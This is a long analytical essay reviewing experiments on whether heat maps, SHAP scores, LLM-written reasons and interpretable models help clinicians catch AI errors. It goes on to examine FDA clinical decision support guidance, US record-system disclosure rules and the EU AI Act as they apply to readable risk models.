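The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against heat maps as a safeguard, because the fault was visible on the screen. Nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased, which may be why many did not take a highlighted collarbone as a warning.

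The result may not apply to every kind of explanation. A heat map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model's prediction, and the clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the prediction depends on age. An additive model would list "age 80 or over" with its contribution to the risk, which is much easier to question. The researchers suggest that text might work better than images, but they did not test this. They also used extreme biases, so subtler ones could be even harder to notice.

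Heat maps have also added little when the model was sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

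### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations. They showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions and asked each for up to three diagnoses per patient. A neural network suggested a diagnosis and was right in about 9.5 of each doctor's 12 cases. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see the prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images.

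Without help, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, since the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with the reasons to 4.4 points better. The study therefore makes it unlikely that written reasons greatly improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

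GPT-4V was also explaining another network's prediction. It could describe features of the photograph that fitted the diagnosis, but not how the network had reached it. Its explanations were therefore plausible at best, so the experiment can't show how doctors would respond to faithful ones.

Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors. It may have, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

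The same problem affects their measure of deference. They called a doctor deferential if all the doctor's correct answers came in cases where the AI was also correct. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of those cases right would still miss all of them about 74% of the time. Xu and colleagues found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the doctors, which they take as further evidence that expertise protects. But students who know less dermatology would meet the definition more often even if they relied on the AI no more than doctors did.

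The written reasons did seem to help doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the advantage held when the AI was wrong. This could be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Participants were right about 70% of the time alone, so there was more room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. When the AI was right, a prediction with written reasons raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, a prediction with reasons lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. People followed the AI more in both cases when they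 saw reasons, so an explanation can raise average accuracy while also doing more harm when the AI is wrong.

### Should the clinician decide first?

Doctors saw the AI's suggestion before answering in half of the experiment's conditions and after answering in the rest. Among doctors who received written reasons, seeing the suggestion first increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

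The evidence for this is mixed. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Deciding first still has one clear advantage for a hospital testing a model, because it records what the clinician would have done alone.

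### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best result so far for written explanations comes from an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

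Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But the rates at which radiologists followed the advice don't support that explanation.

| Share of radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
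|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses (first one counted) | 87.7% | 80.0% |

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. But when GPT-4 had the right diagnosis and a faulty explanation, 94.0% of radiologists followed the step-by-step advice, compared with 81.2% for the diagnosis alone, where the brief output could also contain mistakes. Following a correct diagnosis despite a faulty explanation improves accuracy, but it hardly suggests that radiologists checked the reasoning carefully.

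GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If radiologists accept about 90% of correct advice, one extra correct case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. When they included all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, the reasoning still had an advantage.

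More information does not necessarily encourage more scrutiny. The list of five diagnoses used a format familiar to doctors and gave reasons for and against each option, yet most radiologists followed its first diagnosis when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. An additive model's list of evidence could likewise discourage clinicians from considering a finding it omits.

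### What clinicians like and trust

Other experiments measured clinicians' opinions of explanations rather than the accuracy of their decisions. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three post-hoc explanations of a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres each saw all three explanations for five synthetic patients, in random order.

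An attribution explanation, made with Integrated Gradients, scored how much each measurement raised or lowered the risk. A counterfactual showed which changes, such as a slower heart rate and higher blood pressure, would take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. A rule listed conditions that together were enough to keep the patient there, for example a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20 and two others. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2.

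| Average for each explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's list of five key measurements | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did best on every measure, although the differences were small. When participants rated each type again after finishing all the cases, only attribution's lead in influence remained significant. Most participants wanted short explanations, and 18 of the 39 wanted to see more than one type together.

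Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main type of explanation and argue that explanations can improve decisions. The ratings support the recommendation as a matter of clinicians' preference, but they don't support the claim about decisions. The model and an expert clinician both considered all five patients high risk, so any explanation that increased trust did so for a reasonable prediction. The study can't show whether the same explanation would have increased trust in a bad prediction.

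In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before an operation. They made each decision before and after seeing a system's recommendation. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation in words. Each doctor saw six cases in each format.

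The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final order − first order) / (recommendation − first order)

If a surgeon plans to order two units, sees a recommendation of four and then orders three, the weight is 0.5. Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation added. Among residents, the averages were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Doctors who reported more trust and satisfaction tended to accept more of the advice.

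These large effects show that a clinical explanation can be much more persuasive than a list of scores. Whether that is good depends on whether the recommendation is right. If the system advised four units for a patient who needed two, a senior doctor with a weight of 0.73 would order about three and a half, and one with a weight of 0.34 would order fewer than three.

Clinicians may also like explanations because they agree with what clinicians already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, most participants strongly supported SHAP. Many said it matched their clinical experience, and one remarked, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Clinicians who judge explanations by whether they fit prior beliefs would also approve of a plausible explanation of a faulty model.

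Explanations do not always raise these ratings. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change healthcare professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Less experienced professionals found the tool more helpful, even without an explanation.

Clinicians' ratings of an explanation are also an unreliable guide to how much it influences their decisions, so a hospital that wants to know the effect has to measure the decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it changed their decisions. The blood-ordering study found a link between opinions and acceptance, so the relationship may depend on the task.

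### AICare in two specialties

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied AICare, a system already in use at the participating Chinese hospitals. It predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. The clinician sees a graph of the patient's risk over time, a list of measurements with importance scores, a comparison with other patients, and a summary written by a language model. Like relevance weights, the importance scores don't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk, because they come from attention and run from 0 to 1.

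Sixteen clinicians assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. They reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare, and both differences were significant. They rated its features at about 80 out of 100 for usefulness but its overall usability at 64, and several found the risk graph cluttered.

The results on accuracy are much weaker. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy for eight staff at one hospital, who were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it. Each person assessed five cases in each condition, so they made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians did better with AICare and the three junior ones did worse, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion about the effect of experience.

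In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones, though the recordings included only three junior clinicians. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts challenging the AI's reasoning. They may be right, but people also move a cursor around a graph when they find it hard to read.

AICare was wrong about two of the ten patients used to measure accuracy, so there were few chances to see whether clinicians would catch an error. The study also compared the whole system with no AI, so any benefit could have come from the predicted risk, the graph or the explanations. Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a reason for caution, because it could make clinicians less likely to recheck a wrong answer.

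### Transparent models can hide their errors too

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people notice more errors when the model itself is readable, a question that the experiments on heat maps and written reasons leave open. About 3,800 members of the public took part in a series of experiments, most of which involved estimating New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight.

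People who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with too many bathrooms for its number of bedrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

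This finding matters for inherently interpretable risk models because the participants saw the real calculation, not a post-hoc approximation. A clinician checking whether the invented patient's contributions add up to 30% might likewise fail to notice that her ejection fraction is missing. But clinicians know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, so a wrong contribution may stand out to them.

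Later experiments with clinicians are inconclusive. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations slightly reduced the harm from a biased model, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues found that written reasons made members of the public more vulnerable to errors but had no such effect on doctors. Both studies added explanations to a black box, so neither tested whether a readable model makes its mistakes harder for clinicians to notice.

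### Few direct comparisons

One study of clinicians did include a readable model. Orlowska's thesis at the University of Pavia compared three tools for deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with COVID-19. One was a Bayesian network, which links findings and outcomes by explicit probabilities and is explainable by design. The others were the post-hoc methods SHAP and Araucana. Araucana describes a model's behaviour around one patient as a small decision tree. Clinicians rated how helpful and understandable each tool was and how much mental effort it took.

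The most important result is that clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, though only 50% were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 36 of every 50 wrong ones (72%). Orlowska describes this as potential over-reliance. The overall figure doesn't show whether clinicians accepted fewer errors with the Bayesian network than with SHAP, the comparison that matters most for choosing between the designs.

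Brown and colleagues list four earlier studies that tested different types of explanation on clinicians, but these were mostly rules, attributions and counterfactuals. In McInerney and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the usefulness of text evidence but saw no post-hoc explanation of a black box. Very few experiments, therefore, give clinicians both an inherently interpretable model and a post-hoc explained one for the same patients and then count the errors the clinicians catch.

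The wider literature can't fill the gap, since clinicians helped with validation in only a minority of the 97 studies that Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed. The studies were also inconsistent in reporting rater agreement and subgroup results. Mesinovic and Zhu propose, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should fit medical knowledge and that experts should review it. The next level covers effects on accuracy, time and confidence. A study could therefore meet the minimum with a plausible explanation that doesn't help anyone make a decision.

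The experiments also differ in what they measured. In this table, a dash means the result was not one of the study's main outcomes, and "combined" means the study's main figure pools correct and incorrect predictions.

| Experiment | Liking | Trust | Decisions when the model was right | Decisions when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, X-rays | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, skin | – | – | Yes | Yes |
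| Spitzer and colleagues, scans | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues, deterioration | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Surgeons and physicians, blood orders | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, AICare | Yes | Yes | Combined | Combined |
| Orlowska, COVID-19 | Yes | Through agreement | Combined | Combined |

All three experiments that distinguished correct from incorrect advice used medical images. Studies of models that predict risk from patient records mostly asked clinicians for their opinions of the explanations. The evidence on clinicians catching errors is therefore indirect for a risk model that uses clinical notes.

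### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign clinicians to different designs and give them all the same patients. One group would see a risk alone, and another would see the risk with SHAP scores from a black box. Other groups would see relevance weights, the answers and coefficients of a logistic regression, or the votes of an additive model, and one would work without AI. Every clinician would estimate the risk from the notes, then give a final estimate after seeing the model's output, if their group has one.

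The predicted risk has to be nearly the same in every group. Otherwise a design could appear better because its model was more accurate, which is the problem with Spitzer and colleagues' comparison. The researchers could train all the models on the same records and use only patients for whom the predictions agreed within a few percentage points. The cases should also be ones that clinicians get right fairly often unaided, so that wrong advice can do measurable harm.

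Some predictions would contain planted errors, and the type of error matters. Suppose the correct risk for the invented patient is about 30%, but every group sees 55%. In one version of her case, the language model has misread the X-ray report, and the regression's display shows a value of 0.1 for "clear lungs". In another, the system never retrieved the X-ray report, so the additive model's list leaves it out. A third kind of case would use a misleading pattern from the training data, such as an association between asthma and a lower risk of death.

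If readable displays help by exposing errors, clinicians who see them should catch the misread X-ray and the asthma pattern more often than clinicians who see only a risk. They should do no better at noticing that the X-ray is missing. If they do worse, the display has made them less likely to search the notes, much as the coefficients seem to have distracted people from an unusual apartment.

Another group could see explanations that don't belong to the prediction. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made such explanations by shuffling the contributions among the patient's features, and had experts check that the results were not accidentally sensible. They then showed the explanations to clinicians without saying that they were faulty. If shuffled explanations changed decisions as much as real ones, clinicians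 would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Before a study begins, doctors outside it should agree that the planted errors are errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* did this for a simulation in which intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin and then prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the AI's advice as safe or unsafe. Tracking where clinicians look would also help distinguish those who read an explanation and accepted it from those who never read it.

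The main result should be the share of wrong predictions that clinicians correct, reported alongside the share of right predictions they reject. A display that makes clinicians suspicious of every prediction would lead them to correct more of the wrong ones but also reject more of the right ones. Trust and liking are worth recording too, mainly to see whether they predict either share.

Such a study would be large but feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrected errors from 30% to 45%, it would need about 160 judgements of wrong predictions for each design. If each clinician saw four planted errors among 20 cases, each design would need at least 40 clinicians, and somewhat more because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. Six groups would then need roughly 300 clinicians, fewer than the 457 whom Jabbour and colleagues recruited.

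## A United States rule that asks whether a clinician can review the basis

United States law treats some software differently if a clinician can check the basis for its output, although researchers have not yet established whether readable models help clinicians catch errors. Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, exempted some decision-support software.

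### The four conditions

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
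2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

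To meet the review condition, software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The condition doesn't require proof that clinicians catch errors when they do so.

The condition on images and signals makes many models devices, however well they explain their output. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a model can read "lungs clear on X-ray" in the invented patient's notes and still meet this condition. A model that analysed the X-ray itself would be a device. The condition also covers patterns, and FDA counts repeated measurements, such as hourly heart rates, as a pattern. Bakumenko and colleagues' model combines notes with 48 hours of vital signs, so it would probably be a device.

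### What FDA wants a clinician to be able to review

The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the review condition in other ways. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic
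- a description of the data behind the model, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

A leaflet could cover every item on this list except the last. But FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a full transcript of the document.

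In one of FDA's examples, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because clinicians can't tell which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. This example is the closest the guidance comes to requiring an explanation of a single prediction. However, FDA bases its conclusion on all three gaps in information together, so it is unclear whether omitting the key variables alone would make the software a device.

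### Risk scores and urgent decisions

A model that outputs one risk score has trouble meeting the condition on recommendations, because FDA interprets that condition to exclude a specific diagnostic output. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a town hall on March 11, FDA official Aneesh Deoras confirmed that this policy can cover a single risk score (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, town hall transcript, 2026). The software is still legally a device, so its developer depends on FDA's enforcement policy rather than on the exemption.

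Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet the review condition, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion.

| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device rules not enforced |
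| The same events within the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Device rules not enforced |
| Death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulated as a device |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alert | Regulated as a device |
| Admission for heart failure, from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Regulated as a device |

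Whether software meets the review condition depends on more than the time until the predicted event. Deoras said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the condition, and that software for intensive-care patients isn't automatically a device. The heart-failure example is harder to understand, because FDA considers it time-critical even though a model using daily readings might predict an admission that is still days away.

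The hypothetical patient is in intensive care and already short of breath. A warning that she is developing pulmonary edema would probably be time-critical, in which case none of the four designs would qualify. A model used at discharge to predict readmission is more likely to qualify.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA issued the previous version of the guidance on September 28, 2022. It published a replacement on January 6, 2026, then reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The January 29 version is in force in December 2026. The four conditions in the statute have not changed.

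Under the 2022 guidance, software that produced a single specific output, such as a risk score for one disease, was a device, and the FDA had no general policy of not enforcing device requirements for such software. Urgency also counted against software under both the condition on recommendations and the review condition, but it now counts only under the review condition.

Accounts differ on how much the review condition itself has loosened. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, argues that AI developers now have more leeway because they can describe their "general approach" instead of detailing the algorithm's logic. At the town hall, FDA's Danielle Faruq said the recommendations had not fundamentally changed. The new wording is softer, and a developer might argue that "a neural network trained on patient notes" is an adequate summary.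 But the mammogram example suggests that this summary would also need information about the individual prediction.

### Applying the test to the four designs

This analysis is not legal advice. It assumes the model reads only notes, the decision is not urgent, and the developer has described the data and validation well. The remaining question is what a clinician could review about one patient.

With direct prediction, the clinician sees a risk of 30% and could at most learn which notes the model received. This resembles the mammogram example, and the design seems likely to fail the rule's test. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise predicts that the more software resembles a black box, the more likely FDA is to call it a device. FDA's recommendation on missing inputs would also call for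 an on-screen warning if a length limit had cut off the note with the patient's ejection fraction.

Relevance weighting gives the clinician sentences to check against the notes, and a developer could argue that these are the key variables. But the display doesn't show whether "lungs clear on X-ray" raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the clinician can't see how the model applied its logic to the patient.

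Clinicians can most easily review the logic of a logistic regression on inferred features, because they can redo the sum. Similarly, one of FDA's examples of qualifying software shows how a patient's facts match the criteria in a guideline for kidney failure. The display should also link each answer to its source note so the clinician can check the language model's reading. FDA also wants recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the clinician can understand. A feature labelled "diabetes" that partly reflects how grim the note is would not meet that standard.

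With an additive model, the clinician can review how much each snippet contributed to the prediction. The 2024 system's limit of ten visible snippets might be acceptable if the clinician can also open the full list, because FDA advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and make further detail available. Missing evidence is a more serious problem, because FDA doesn't want the inputs to omit material information. Software can easily report that a blood test is missing, but it can't report an X-ray finding that its language model overlooked. CALM avoids this problem, but a single score for a long section may not identify the key variables.

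### Does a post-hoc explanation show the basis?

A developer could add SHAP scores to a black-box model and present the highest-scoring inputs as the key variables. Whether this would satisfy the review condition depends on what "basis" means, and FDA doesn't define the term.

In two of FDA's three detailed examples of software that meets the review condition, the basis for the recommendation is a practice guideline or a set of clinical studies. A clinician can read these and reach an independent conclusion without knowing how the software works. A model trained on old records isn't based on a guideline, so its basis could mean either the training data and validation results, which a developer can describe for any model, or the calculation that turned a particular patient's record into a risk of, for example, 30%.

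If "basis" means the calculation, an additive model's votes are part of the basis, while SHAP scores only summarise how the black box responds to its inputs. A clinician reviewing SHAP scores would know which findings mattered but could miss that they mattered only in combination, as with the invented patient's ejection fraction and leg swelling. A language model's written reasons are a weaker substitute because they may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Deoras said only that software using a large language model may qualify if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review.

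FDA's mammogram example refers to variables that "influenced" the recommendations, so an explanation that names the wrong variables should not count. But the guidance has no test for whether an explanation is faithful. It says developers may need usability testing, and Deoras said FDA had no specific recommendations for what that testing should show. FDA also expects adequate background information from developers of proprietary models, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) treats proprietary algorithms as an open question.

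On the most sensible reading, a post-hoc explanation can support the review condition if the developer has tested it against the model, for example by changing the top-ranked inputs, and tells clinicians what the scores leave out. An untested explanation should not be enough, even if it is plausible. FDA could disagree with this reading.

A model can also meet the conditions without being accurate. If software is exempt, the FDA doesn't review it before hospitals use it, so a readable model may get less outside scrutiny than a black box. Hospitals then have to obtain evidence of its accuracy themselves.

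### Disclosure by certified record systems

Another federal rule has required some of that evidence. Since January 2025, federally certified record systems have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

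HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a definition of predictive tools that covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data", so all four designs fall within it. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, explains in *Decision Support Interventions* that the duty applies even if another company built the tool, provided the record system's developer supplies it as part of the certified product.

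The requirement still applies in early December 2026, but ONC has issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons are that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the descriptions' main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside.

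That objection is convincing. The 31 attributes could help a committee decide whether to trust the model at all, though they could never have shown a clinician why the invented patient's risk was 30%. FDA's guidance recommends some of the same disclosures, but it is not binding and addresses only developers who want the exemption. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every update. A hospital choosing an additive model should do this too, because a list of each variable's contribution to the prediction doesn't show where the training patients came from.

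### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes medical software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers only a separate list of uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical software in general. Under the Act as adopted, all three articles were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and Articles 13 and 14 to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European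 Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for devices. The original dates may therefore have changed, and hospitals can find the current ones in the Act's latest consolidated text.
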